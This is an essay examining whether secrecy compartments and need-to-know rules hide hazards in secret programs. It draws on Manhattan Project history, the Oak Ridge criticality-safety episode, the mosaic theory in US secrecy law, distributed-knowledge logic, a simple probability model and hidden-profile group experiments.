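# How compartmentalization and need-to-know rules hide hazards inside secret programs

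## What compartmentalization is and why it might hide dangers

Compartmentalization means dividing a program's secret information into parts and giving only a named group access to each, even among people cleared to handle secrets. Weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies use it so that one spy or careless talker can reveal only a fraction of the information. In the United States, the practice took its modern form in 1940 and spread through the wartime project to build the atomic bomb. Critics, from physicists on that project to the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001, have argued that it also harms the organizations that use it. Some dangers are recognizable only to someone who knows several facts, or the theory needed to interpret one, and a compartmentalized program may have no such person.

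### Clearances, need-to-know and compartments

Classification is the official decision to keep a piece of information secret. Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), US officials may classify information only if they can identify or describe the damage that its disclosure could do to national security. They classify it as Confidential if they expect disclosure to cause "damage", Secret if they expect "serious damage", and Top Secret if they expect "exceptionally grave damage". A clearance is an official finding that the government can trust a person with secrets up to a given level.

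A clearance alone does not give a person access to classified information. The IT Law Wiki, summarizing the order, says a person must also show eligibility to the agency, sign a nondisclosure agreement, and need to know the information. Under the need-to-know rule, a cleared person receives information only if an assigned task requires it. Whoever holds the information decides whether to share it, after checking the identity, clearance and need of the colleague asking. Agencies can waive the requirement for former presidents and vice presidents, some former appointees and historical researchers, who are mostly looking back on finished work rather than working alongside the holder. A compartment formalizes the rule further by restricting information about one part of a program to a list of named people. Officials must read a person in, or formally admit them, before they see any of it.

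Ruth Novak, an invented engineer, designs valves for the fuel tank of a secret missile. She holds a Top Secret clearance, has signed the agreement and belongs to the fuel-system compartment. She asks an electronics engineer, who has the same clearance but belongs to the guidance compartment, what sits behind the bulkhead next to her tank and how hot it gets. He has to refuse. Her valve specification already gives a temperature range, so under the need-to-know rule she does not need the answer. Nobody doubts her loyalty or is hiding a fault from her. But if the guidance unit runs hotter than whoever wrote the specification assumed, she will not learn it from him. He has never heard of her valve, so he has no reason to mention the heat.

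### Ignorant outsiders, ignorant insiders and cover-ups

The historian Alex Wellerstein has described nuclear secrecy as a kind of slicing that ends with "some people knowing things, and other people not". Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues (2023) discuss this definition at length in *Roundtable Review 15-11*. The definition covers at least three practices that people often treat as one.

Compartmentalization can keep outsiders ignorant, and during the Second World War those outsiders included the US Congress. Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* explains that project leaders thought Germany probably could not stop the American bomb by learning of it, but Congress could, by cutting the money or forcing a public debate. In February 1945 Representative Albert Engel, who sat on the committee that approved the budget, complained to the Secretary of War that he had only rumors to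 go on, including one that a barrel of the new substance would destroy Berlin. He got a guided tour of one site in May. In September 2026 the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* made a similar complaint, arguing that excessive classification leaves lawmakers and the public unable to judge whether the government acts lawfully or effectively.

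Compartmentalization in the strict sense means keeping insiders, such as Novak and her colleague, ignorant of each other's work.

Secrecy can also be used to conceal a danger that somebody already knows about. The Obama administration's order forbids officials to classify information in order to hide violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to spare a person or agency embarrassment. The ban suggests that some officials are tempted to do so. The legal scholar Sudha Setty, a contributor to the discussion by Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues, says that officials have used nuclear secrecy to cover up malfunctions, particularly those that did great harm to people and the environment.

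These practices differ in who knows about the danger. When officials conceal a danger, a subpoena or a whistleblower can expose it, because someone knows about it or a file records it. Compartments can hide a danger even when everyone is honest, and there may be no file to find. This last possibility needs testing, and a disaster that officials covered up afterwards is evidence for it only if the division of knowledge helped cause the disaster. Real cases usually mix these practices. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* reports that officials at one wartime uranium plant gave workers a plausible but false account of the process they were running and what it made, which kept the workers ignorant by deceiving them.

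### The rule of 1940 and General Groves

American nuclear scientists first tried to keep secrets from outsiders. According to Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, from February 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then at Columbia University, pressed his colleagues to hold back papers on uranium fission so that Germany could not use them. A year later, civilians wrote the rule that limited what insiders could know. In June 1940 President Roosevelt approved the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), through which scientists were to learn what weapons the armed services needed and advise them on the latest science. Many officers below the top ranks were skeptical, so the committee set out to prove that academics, who were used to publishing, could keep secrets. Its members swore an oath of allegiance, its chief investigators signed secrecy pledges, and it resolved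 to give nobody classified information "except that needed for the performance of the particular tasks" entrusted to him.

Formal classification was itself new; Roosevelt issued the first executive order on it in the same year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*. The NDRC's secretary later judged that the committee had not needed so rigid a rule, though he thought it had probably made the services readier to share their own secrets in the early months. Quist concludes that leading scientific administrators adopted compartmentalization to win the military's confidence, although people often presume that the military first imposed it on the scientists. In his account, the administrators did not base the decision on how well or how safely scientists would work when separated.

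The Army took over the bomb project in June 1942 and carried the rule much further. General Leslie Groves ran the project through an engineering organization called the Manhattan District. Under its regulations, a person could have information only if he needed it to do his job, and only the amount "necessary for him to execute his function." Groves's policy gave no one access "solely by virtue of his commission or official position." Another regulation organized employees into small teams and barred each team from inspecting or discussing the work of the others. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, the Army also broke up plant blueprints before distributing them, ordered equipment on the condition that no firm make and assemble an item in one place, and split orders for raw materials among several suppliers.

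Laboratories that wanted to exchange data needed a written agreement. The one that Groves negotiated in June 1943 with the heads of the Chicago and Los Alamos laboratories named the individuals who could talk to each other and listed the subjects they could not raise, such as the plutonium-producing reactors and the timetable. Its basic test was that information should pass only if it would "benefit work at both Chicago and Los Alamos." Read literally, that test would exclude a fact that was vital to one laboratory's safety but useless to the laboratory that held it. The negotiators presumably did not intend this, since they said they wanted exchange to be as rapid as possible. A laboratory could still apply to Groves for special permission, but somebody first had to know that there was something to ask for.

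Groves gave two reasons for compartmentalization. He called it "the very heart of security," and he said it imposed discipline by making people "stick to their knitting." He was blunter about discipline in 1954 testimony that Quist quotes, explaining that he had not told even his laboratory directors everything because the project held so much of scientific interest that they would have been "frittering from one thing to another." Quist suspects a further motive. Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, remarked in 1950 that such a project required secrecy "to avoid interference with any such command."

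Compartmentalization was never complete. At Los Alamos the director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on weekly scientific meetings, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014) describes the white badges that admitted senior staff to his talks on the project's progress and problems. In a June 1943 memo, Oppenheimer sought a compromise between the free exchange that most of the scientists wanted and Groves's compartments. The need-to-know rule still applied to junior staff at Los Alamos and to workers at the project's other sites.

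### Szilard's complaint

Szilard, who had been among the first to ask for secrecy toward Germany, became the best-known critic of secrecy between colleagues. On 10 December 1945 he told a Senate committee that compartments had delayed the bomb by eighteen months. American scientists, he said, had failed to see that they could produce enough light uranium, the isotope U-235, for a bomb, because different people held the facts needed to reach that conclusion. As he put it, "the two two's were in a different compartment." British scientists, who worked without compartments, drew the conclusion and passed it to Washington in mid-1941. Leviero reported in *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea* that the committee's chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, was struck enough to have an Army captain in the room take the transcript to Groves in case he wanted to reply.

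This is one participant's reconstruction of what would have happened without compartments, and his dates fit it only loosely. He said the Americans should have reached the conclusion in the autumn of 1940, but also that compartments had been in force only since November 1940, so there was little of that autumn left for them to affect. They could still explain why the mistake lasted into 1941. Other witnesses agreed with him in part. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, saying that the policy amounted to working "with three hands tied behind your back." James Franck, a physicist on the project, conceded in September 1945 that the officers had been right to be unrelenting, but called the wasted talent and lost time a "stiff price" for the country.

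All of them were measuring time, not safety. In Szilard's example, compartmentalization kept people from combining facts that would have revealed an opportunity. It could in principle hide a hazard in the same way.

### The argument to be tested

Put as a chain of premises, the case against compartments runs as follows.

1. *Recognizing some hazards takes several facts, or a piece of theory.* Novak's valve looks dangerous only to someone who knows both how hot the guidance unit runs and at what temperature her seal softens. Secrecy law already grants the general point, since the Obama administration's order allows officials to classify a collection of unclassified items when together they reveal a connection that none of them reveals alone. Against this, a great many dangers show themselves in a single fact, such as a burn or a gauge in the red, and need no assembling.

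2. *Need-to-know hands out facts by task.* Groves's regulations measured each person's share of knowledge by his function, and a hazard that arises between two functions is part of neither. But a program can make safety somebody's task, and that person then needs to know whatever bears on it.

3. *The people who hand out facts cannot know in advance which ones matter for safety.* The electronics engineer would have to know about the valve before he could see that his temperature was worth passing on. A defender of the system can answer that someone at the top sees everything, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says Groves alone did, and can send each warning where it belongs.

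4. *Informal routes do not repair the gap.* Conscientious people obey the rules, and those who break them can pass on only what they already think important. Szilard himself supplied the objection when he testified that men from other sites would drop into his office and tell him things he was not supposed to know.

If all four premises hold for the same hazard, the program will recognize it late or not at all.

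Another of Szilard's stories shows why such delays matter. The Navy had developed a way of enriching uranium by liquid thermal diffusion, and the bomb project didn't use it until 1944, although Groves had known of the Navy's pilot plant since December 1942. According to the testimony that Quist reproduces, at least two scientists broke the rules to tell Oppenheimer about the method, and he then requested the same information through official channels. An Army representative later said that the resulting plant shortened the war by a week. The informal route worked, but it depended on who happened to talk to whom. One of the men had complained to Szilard six months earlier that nothing was being done, and Szilard, by his own regretful account, had not acted. That six-month delay made the project somewhat less efficient, but a similar delay in reporting a hazard could allow an accident to happen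 first.

An accident in a secret program supports the argument only if someone in the program had the missing knowledge and could have shared it, and a secrecy rule kept it from people who could have acted on it. Hurry, rank and lack of money also keep people from learning facts, even in organizations with no secrets. The oldest case to test this way is the wartime uranium works at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where, according to a well-known account, workers did not know what made their material dangerous.

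## Workers not told what makes their material dangerous: uranium at Oak Ridge

During the war the Manhattan Project enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, raising its share of the isotope U-235. The Y-12 plant separated the isotopes with electromagnets, while the K-25 plant used gaseous diffusion, forcing a uranium gas through porous barriers. In a well-known account by the physicist Richard Feynman, who spent the war at Los Alamos, staff at Oak Ridge were handling uranium solutions without knowing that water makes enriched uranium far more dangerous.

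### Why water matters

When a neutron strikes a nucleus of U-235, the nucleus can split, releasing energy and two or three neutrons. This is called fission. Each of these neutrons may split another nucleus, escape through the surface of the material, or be absorbed by a nucleus that does not split. The reproduction factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. If k is 0.9, a hundred fissions lead to ninety, then to eighty-one, and the chain dies out. If k is 1, the chain sustains itself and the material has reached criticality, and if k is above 1, the reaction grows.

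The critical mass is the amount of material that brings k to 1, and it varies enormously with conditions. *Nuclear Safety Guide* (Callihan, Ozeroff and colleagues, 1956) set out these conditions for people who ran American nuclear plants. Shape matters because neutrons escape through the surface, so a narrow enough pipe can hold any quantity of solution safely, while a drum of the same solution may go critical. Surroundings also matter because concrete, water and even human bodies reflect some of the escaping neutrons back.

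Water mixed with the uranium has the largest effect. Fission releases fast neutrons, but slow neutrons split U-235 much more readily. Water slows neutrons because it contains hydrogen, whose nuclei weigh about as much as a neutron, so each collision takes away a good part of the neutron's speed. Callihan and colleagues put the critical mass at a few tens of kilograms for dry metal, but only a few hundred grams at the most dangerous concentration in water. In very dilute solutions, hydrogen absorbs so many neutrons that no amount of uranium will go critical.

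Spacing also matters because neutrons that leave one container can enter the next. Two boxes that are each well below the critical mass may be critical together if they are close enough, even with a wall between them.

The margin can be thin. The guide describes a cylinder ten inches across, surrounded by a reflector and containing a strong uranium solution. At a depth of 3.8 inches, the solution holds 2.2 kilograms of U-235 and k is 0.9. Adding 900 grams raises the level to 5.3 inches and k to 1. Another 67 grams, about a tenth of an inch of liquid, puts the reaction completely out of control.

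Ordinary radiation detectors give almost no warning, because radiation barely rises until the vessel has passed criticality. In the accidents the guide describes, all of which happened during experiments, the burst released about one kilowatt-hour, roughly enough to bring ten liters of cold water to a boil. The vessels were open and did not explode, though some bent. The radiation was strong enough to kill a person standing within a few feet.

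### Segrè's visit and Feynman's

Feynman's account in *Los Alamos From Below*, a talk he gave decades later, begins when Oak Ridge was producing its first tiny samples of enriched uranium and practicing the chemistry for the vats that would follow. The staff there kept making mistakes in measuring how much U-235 a sample contained (the assay), although Los Alamos had sent instructions. Emilio Segrè, a physicist at Los Alamos, said he would have to go and watch them. The Army refused at first because its policy was to keep Los Alamos information in one place. Senior people at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and the workers under them did not even know they were separating uranium.

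Segrè insisted on going, and eventually went. Walking through the plant, he saw men wheeling a large bottle of green liquid, a solution of uranium nitrate that was not yet enriched. He asked whether they would handle the enriched solution the same way, and they said they would. "Won't it explode?" he asked. According to Feynman, the Army took the alarm that followed as proof that nobody should have told the workers anything.

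Army officers had considered the danger. They knew roughly how much U-235 a bomb required, which Feynman gives as "20 kilograms or whatever it was," and reasoned that the plant would never hold that much purified material. This reasoning was sensible for dry metal, but they did not know that in water about a hundredth as much could sustain a chain reaction. When they decided what Oak Ridge needed to know, they were also making a safety judgment with an incomplete understanding of the physics.

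Some people at Oak Ridge knew the other half. Feynman does not date Segrè's visit, but Y-12 National Security Complex's *Oak Ridge Critical Experiment Facility (Building 9213)* records that a reactor at the neighboring X-10 site first went critical on 4 November 1943. That reactor depended on slowing neutrons, which it did with graphite instead of water, so the people who ran it understood the effect very well.

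Oppenheimer telegraphed Segrè to go through the whole plant and note where uranium would collect. At Los Alamos, Robert Christy's group calculated safe amounts for solutions while Feynman's did the same for dry powder in boxes. Christy was supposed to deliver the results but caught pneumonia, so Feynman went instead. Feynman found things worse than Segrè had reported, because Segrè had noticed big lots of boxes in one room but missed the boxes in the room on the other side of the wall. The problems were fairly easy to fix by adding cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and keeping the boxes apart.

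Before Feynman could explain this to the company's managers, its technical staff and the generals, a lieutenant brought him the colonel's order to give them the rules without explaining how neutrons worked. Oppenheimer had given Feynman a threat to use if the most capable technical people did not come to the meeting, and Feynman adapted it. He said Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the safety of the plant unless the staff there were fully informed. The colonel asked for five minutes to think, then told him to go ahead.

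After the meeting, the plant set up small groups to make their own calculations, and engineers started redesigning the works that would handle enriched material. When Feynman returned a few months later, they told him that no single stuck valve could now cause a dangerous accumulation. He could not read the blueprints, so he pointed to a symbol and asked what would happen if that valve stuck, hoping to find out whether it was a valve at all. The engineers traced the pipes and found that, if it stuck, it could cause such an accumulation. Feynman had picked it by pure luck, but the engineers could see the flaw because by then they knew what they were trying to prevent.

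### Rules without reasons

A pipe too narrow for a chain reaction protects workers who know nothing about neutrons, so Feynman was not literally right when he told the colonel that without an explanation it would be "impossible for them to obey a bunch of rules." Callihan and colleagues wanted plants to understand criticality, but their last step was still for plants to write detailed operating rules and enforce them rigorously.

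It is easier to defend the weaker claim that somebody at the plant has to know the reasons, because no one can write rules for every situation in advance. Suppose, for example, that a foreman has learned only that cadmium makes uranium solutions safer, and he coats the outside of a thin-walled tank with it. According to the guide, the coating brings a tank standing in air closer to criticality because it reflects escaping neutrons back inside, although the same coating makes a tank under water safer. Even dissolving cadmium in the solution, as Feynman advised, had a drawback that a bare rule would not reveal, since someone had to remove the cadmium when purifying the uranium. By 1956 plants generally avoided such absorbers.

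The colonel agreed to a briefing for managers and technical staff, which is about as much as the weaker claim requires. Feynman does not say that anyone passed the explanation on to the men with the bottle.

Knowing the reasons was not enough to keep people safe either. *Weapon Physics Division*, a chapter of the official Los Alamos history, describes wartime tests in which specialists put enriched uranium in water to learn when accidental flooding would be dangerous. In one test, they slowly let water into a container holding uranium surrounded by polythene. The uranium went critical sooner than they expected, and the reaction became intense before they could lower the water. One man lost a little hair. Louis Slotin, who taught other scientists to do such tests by hand, died in May 1946 after a tool slipped during one of his own experiments.

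### The computing group

Feynman drew much the same lesson from a group at Los Alamos that used IBM punched-card machines to simulate the bomb's explosion. Most of the operators were soldiers with technical training, and nobody had told them what their numbers meant. They had finished three problems in nine months when Feynman took over. He later said that "all that had to be done was to tell them what it was." After Oppenheimer got special permission from the security staff and Feynman gave the soldiers a lecture on the project, they worked nights without supervision, invented better methods and finished nine problems in three months.

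Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project*, confirms a large jump in the group's output. He dates the lecture to about March 1945, when the group completed no problems, and counts 12 over the next four months, compared with less than one a month before. But other things had changed. In January Feynman had replaced Stanley Frankel, who by Feynman's account had stopped supervising anybody because he was too busy playing with the machines. The group had also been using faster multipliers since November 1944, though these can hardly explain a jump that came in April.

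According to Archer, much of the gain came from running up to three problems at once, on cards of different colors, so that fewer machines stood idle. Lewis (2021), in *Trinity by the Numbers*, credits this idea to the soldiers and places it after the lecture. If he is right, the lecture may have led to the idea, and the two explanations for the gain would be compatible.

Lewis says that nobody gave a similar lecture to the roughly 25 people at Los Alamos, many of them scientists' wives or members of the Women's Army Corps, who did calculations on desk machines. In a trial before the IBM equipment arrived, they matched the speed its planners had predicted for it. In a later race, they nearly tied with the machines for two days, until they tired. A short race is a poor comparison with months of work, but it suggests that people can do a well-defined task quickly without knowing what it is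 for.

The larger problem is that the anecdote is about output. Its closest connection to safety is the soldiers' method of repairing mistakes. They noticed that a wrong number spread only to neighboring cards, so they recomputed about ten cards around it without stopping the main run. This shows some alertness to error, but it does not show whether a uranium worker who knew the purpose of his plant would have noticed a dangerous stack of boxes.

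### How real the danger was

Feynman was a practiced storyteller and was not present for Segrè's part of the Oak Ridge story, but earlier testimony supports his account. Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, testified at the same 1945 Senate hearings as Szilard. In Quist's summary, Urey said that Y-12's staff learned of the criticality problem with their solutions only because compartmentalization broke down when a Los Alamos scientist happened to visit.

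Urey, too, was probably speaking secondhand. He told the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) that he had directed the Columbia University laboratory that studied the diffusion process, which was used at K-25, not Y-12. Many scientists also shared Szilard's dislike of compartmentalization and would have welcomed such a story.

Quist writes only that an accident "allegedly almost occurred." He qualifies the claim because J. M. Googin, a Y-12 veteran, told him in a private communication in July 1988 that the staff had known criticality was possible and had designed their equipment accordingly. The visitor from Los Alamos suggested a larger safety factor, which the plant adopted, but later measurements showed that the original equipment would have been safe.

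Googin was defending his own plant more than forty years after the event, and Quist does not give the measurements. Yet much of what Googin said is compatible with Feynman's story, because the designers may have understood criticality while the men on the floor did not. The visitors were alarmed to see bottles wheeled around and boxes stacked on both sides of a wall, and safe process equipment would not have made either practice safe.

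The two accounts do conflict over what the technical staff knew. Feynman says that his audience "had never heard of" slow neutrons or the need to keep material apart, and that the plant had paid no attention to safety at all. The last claim is hard to believe of the project as a whole, which reported to the Senate committee an industrial accident rate 62 percent below that of comparable private industry. But staff could prevent ordinary industrial accidents without knowing about neutrons. Either Feynman exaggerated his listeners' ignorance or Googin exaggerated their knowledge. Their recollections are the only evidence, so there is no way to tell which.

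Urey and Feynman both place Segrè's visit before the plant was making highly enriched solutions in quantity, so this was not a near miss in the usual sense. The staff's later work would have created the danger, and they might have learned safer practices by then. An accident would most likely have killed the people standing nearby. Judging by the open-vessel accidents in the 1956 guide, Feynman overstated the danger when he said the plant "would have blown up."

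Evidence about K-25 does not settle what people at Y-12 knew. In a letter to a journal, *Comments on the "Weinberg" Issue*, Dixon Callihan (1985) wrote that he was "confident" that K-25's designers had recognized the risk early and guarded against it as far as their knowledge allowed. His opinion carries weight because he was also first author of the 1956 guide. But he does not say that he saw the designers do this, and Y-12 National Security Complex dates his work on K-25's criticality problems from late 1945. The experiments he describes, on mixtures with more than 90 percent U-235, began in early 1946, after the war. If he is right, the designers of at least one Oak Ridge plant knew of the hazard despite the need-to-know rule.

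Wartime papers would be better evidence than any of these memories. Oppenheimer's telegram, the tables that Christy and Feynman calculated, and drawings of the Y-12 equipment from before and after the visit would show what the plant changed and how much it had needed to change.

The recollections alone support a fairly modest version of the story. Urey, Feynman and Googin all describe a visit from Los Alamos that led to action on safety at the plant, and none of them describes an accident. Feynman also saw that an officer wanted to withhold the reasons for safety rules but gave way when challenged. Los Alamos had knowledge that bore on the plant's safety, and a secrecy policy hindered sharing it. Whether the policy hid the hazard from Y-12's designers depends on whether Googin was right. If he was wrong, they learned of it largely by chance, because Segrè had gone to Oak Ridge to correct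 its assays.

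## Dangers that show only when separate facts are combined

Segrè recognized the danger at Oak Ridge because he saw the bottle and already knew the physics. The case against compartments depends on other hazards, which people can see only by combining more facts. Since the 1970s, US government lawyers have used a similar idea, that facts can reveal more together than separately, to argue for keeping more information secret.

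### The mosaic theory

The mosaic theory is the legal argument that officials may withhold harmless items because an adversary could combine them into something harmful. It comes from a working rule of intelligence analysts. In a passage in FreeGovInfo's *New paper on "The Mosaic Theory"*, the legal scholar David Pozen describes items "of limited or no utility to their possessor" that gain significance when combined with other items.

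In one early case, 27 people and organizations that had opposed the Vietnam War sued officials of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. From 1967 to 1973, in operation MINARET, the NSA searched foreign signals for names on watchlists, including about 1,200 Americans whose names other agencies had supplied. The plaintiffs wanted to know whether the NSA had acquired their messages, but the Secretary of Defense refused to say. Judge Robb upheld the refusal in *Halkin v. Helms* (1979). An outsider who compared 27 answers with the plaintiffs' own records of their calls and cables could get help working out which channels the agency could read, even though a single yes might look harmless.

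The U.S. Supreme Court adopted this reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). The case concerned MKULTRA, a program in which the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) paid for research on drugs and brainwashing. Two people had used the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public demand government records, to ask who did the research and where. The Court let the CIA's director withhold the names of both the researchers and their institutions, because a well-informed observer could often deduce who a researcher was from the institution. Quoting *Halkin*, it said that a detail which seems trivial to the uninformed may be "of great moment to one who has a broad view of the scene." For example, if the CIA subscribed to an obscure East European technical journal that anyone could buy, the Court said, disclosing this could spoil the journal's value as a source.

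The rule that lets officials classify a collection of unclassified items follows the same logic, but it is stricter as written. The version that binds NASA, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Compilation* (2013), requires that the connection revealed by the collection itself qualify for classification. In *Sims*, the Court required only that an item might help an observer identify a source.

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) once tested files it had already released and concluded that someone could combine innocuous details from them to identify an informant, according to MuckRock's *Operation Mosaic*, a public request for records of the test. In a later appeals court opinion, Judge Williams confirmed that the FBI's director had described the test in a 1982 article. The FBI had an interest in this conclusion, which supported releasing less information.

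In *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005), Pozen, then a law student, called the theory "essentially valid" but argued that agencies applied it in ways that nobody could falsify. Agencies had begun to use it more aggressively after the attacks of September 2001. To show that an item is harmless in every combination, a challenger would need to know all the other items, which the agency need not produce. In *Sims*, the Court accepted that even explaining a refusal might inform a foreign intelligence service. Pozen wanted judges to examine such claims more closely. Jaffer wrote in *The Mosaic Theory* (2010) that the theory is uncontroversial as a statement of fact, but that officials usually offer it as an argument for doing something.

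Pozen's objection also applies to blaming compartments for accidents. After almost any accident, an investigator can find a few scattered facts that would have revealed the danger if someone had combined them. Anyone who blames compartments therefore needs to show, for each accident, who held those facts and which secrecy rule kept them apart.

### Turning the theory round

If an adversary can learn more from combined facts than from separate ones, so can a safety engineer, but compartments keep both from combining them. Lawyers have also used this mosaic theory against the government in surveillance law. Just Security, an online forum on law and national security, describes opinions in which Justices Alito and Sotomayor supported a mosaic approach to surveillance, which considers how long officials have watched a person and how much information they have gathered.

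The argument in *Sims* also depends on someone seeing all the facts together, which may not happen in a secret program. The Court deferred to the CIA's director because he, unlike judges, "must of course be familiar with 'the whole picture.'" Congress had created the CIA in 1947, with Pearl Harbor in mind, partly to "correlate and evaluate" intelligence, so combining facts was the agency's job. In a weapons program, people join a compartment to build a valve or a guidance unit, and it may be nobody's job to combine facts from several compartments.

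The analogy fails in an important respect, because an adversary knows that there is a secret, chooses what to look for and collects anything that might bear on it, while staff may not know that there is a pattern to find. The guidance engineer who turned Ruth Novak away was in that position. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* suggests that groups may overlook fewer of their members' private facts if they believe their task has a demonstrably correct answer. A spy or an accident investigator usually believes this, but an engineer doing routine work does not.

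In other ways staff are better placed than a spy. They can measure the temperature, open the casing, run a test, or see a small failure before a large one. The FBI's test therefore makes it plausible that a program can contain hazards that nobody inside has pieced together, but it doesn't show how common they are.

### Distributed knowledge

In computer science, a group has "distributed knowledge" of a fact if someone who knew everything that each member knows would know that fact (Halpern and Moses, 1990, *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*). For example, if one person knows that ψ is true and another knows that ψ implies φ, together they have distributed knowledge of φ, though neither may know φ. At Oak Ridge, the men with the bottle knew that they would wheel the enriched liquid around in the same way, and Segrè knew what could happen if they did.

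Halpern and Moses place distributed knowledge, written D, at the bottom of a ladder. Above it come S, meaning that someone in the group knows the fact, and E, meaning that everyone does. At the top is C, common knowledge, when everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each level implies the ones below it:

C φ ⊃ E φ ⊃ S φ ⊃ D φ ⊃ φ

Whether the levels of group knowledge differ depends on how the group stores information. If several processors share one memory, the levels coincide, and each processor already has whatever the group could work out by pooling its information. If each processor has its own memory and can communicate only by sending messages, the levels are all distinct. A compartmentalized program resembles the second arrangement, except that most messages between compartments also need permission.

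Halpern and Moses use the term "fact discovery" for the process by which someone learns a fact that had been available only by combining what several parties knew. One of their examples is deadlock, a kind of hazard in which each of several processors waits for another to act first, so none can proceed. The circle of waiting shows only when the processors' records are combined. Engineers write an algorithm to detect the deadlock rather than rely on a processor happening to come across it.

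The upper levels matter too, because they determine what people can infer from each other's silence. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with a puzzle about muddy children. Suppose that Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's but not their own. Their father tells them together that at least one of them is muddy, which each already knew, and asks each whether they can prove that they are muddy. Both say no. Alice reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud, realized that he was the muddy one, and said yes. So she must be muddy. If the father had taken each child aside to say the same thing, she could not have reasoned this way, because for all she knew, Bob had never heard that anybody was muddy.

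Officials can create the same gap by reading people into a compartment one at a time. Novak may take the guidance engineer's silence as a sign that her valve is safe, but that inference is sound only if she knows that he knows about the valve.

Distributed knowledge is defined in terms of an idealized person who has collected all the facts and draws whatever conclusion follows. Real people might not draw it, but the first question is how often one person would have all the facts.

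### How often one person would hold every fact

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers do not describe any real program. A program has n staff. Each of them holds any given fact with probability q, and recognizing a certain hazard takes k facts. If holding one fact is independent of holding another, one person holds all k with probability q^k and lacks at least one with probability 1 − q^k. The chance that at least one of the n staff holds them all is

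1 − (1 − q^k)^n

For a program with 1,000 staff, this gives:

| Facts needed (k) | Each person holds 10% of the facts | Each person holds 20% of the facts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 9.5% | 80% |
| 5 | 1% | 27% |

In the bottom row of the 10 percent column, about 100 people know each of the five facts, so the staff as a whole almost certainly have distributed knowledge of the hazard. A manager who checked the facts one by one would find each widely known, but there is a 99 percent chance that nobody knows all five.

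Giving each person more of the facts raises the chance that someone holds all the facts needed to see a hazard far more than hiring does. While that chance is small, it is close to n × q^k, where n is the number of people, q is the share of facts each person holds, and k is the number of facts needed. Doubling the staff therefore roughly doubles the chance, while doubling q multiplies it by about 2^k. For a five-fact hazard in a program of 1,000 people who each hold 10 percent of the facts, 2^k is 32, but the true increase is a little smaller, from 1 to 27 percent. To reach even odds, the program could grow to about 69,000 people or raise each person's share to about 23 percent. Wider sharing also lets any one spy take more, a risk that this calculation leaves out.

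Independence means that someone who knows one fact is no more likely than anyone else to know another. Officials deliberately draw compartments so that this isn't true. Suppose they divide the same 1,000 people into ten compartments of 100, and each person knows everything in their own compartment and nothing in the others. Everyone still knows a tenth of the facts, but someone can know all the facts behind a hazard only if those facts are in the same compartment. If the facts are distributed among the compartments at random, the chance of this is 1 percent for a three-fact hazard, compared with 63 percent under independence, and one in 10,000 for a five-fact hazard.

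Related facts tend to fall in the same compartment rather than at random. Most of the facts needed to recognize a fuel leak, for example, are probably in the fuel compartment, where 100 people hold all of them. So strict compartments may do little to hide hazards that arise within one compartment, but a great deal to hide those that arise between two, like Novak's. Gossip, transfers and senior staff who belong to several compartments all raise the chance that one person holds all the necessary facts. A single chief who held every fact would raise that chance to 100 percent.

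As that last figure shows, the model leaves out whether a person who holds the facts notices what they mean. If a person who holds all the facts behind a hazard has only one chance in ten of noticing it, the 63 percent in the table falls to 9.5 percent. The chief's chance of noticing may be even lower, because the three relevant facts lie among thousands of irrelevant ones.

### When nothing stops people from sharing

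Psychologists have tested whether people who each hold only some of the facts can solve the problem by meeting and comparing what they know. In the task they use, called a hidden profile, the facts that everyone in the group knows favor a poor choice, while the facts that only one member knows favor a better one.

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Stasser and Titus asked students at Miami University in Ohio to choose a student body president from three invented candidates. Each candidate's full profile had 16 items, such as grades, hobbies and views on dormitory visiting hours. Candidate A had eight good points, four neutral and four bad. B and C each had four good, eight neutral and four bad, so A was the best candidate by the qualities students had said they valued.

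In some groups of four, every member read all of this. In others, the researchers split it among the members. In one version, each member read only two of A's eight good points but all four of his bad ones, and all four of B's good points but only one of his bad ones. No good point about A went to more than one member, so the group together had all eight. The researchers told everyone that the others might have information they lacked. The students then returned their sheets and talked until they agreed.

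Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83 percent chose A, compared with 18 percent of the 38 groups with divided information that reached a decision. Discussion did not correct the impression that students with divided information had formed from their sheets. In the version just described, 25 percent of the students preferred A before the discussion and 20 percent after it, while support for B rose from 61 to 75 percent. All seven groups with divided information that chose A had at least two members who favored him before the discussion.

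Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help, so in another version they split each group, with half leaning toward B and half toward C. These groups chose A no more often.

Their explanation starts with probability. If each of the four members has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any item he knows, an item known to only one member comes up 30 percent of the time, while an item known to all four comes up 76 percent of the time because any of them may mention it. People also tend to recall and argue for whatever supports the choice they already favor. After the discussions, students in the divided groups remembered more good points about the winner than before, and most of these were points that everyone had read at the start.

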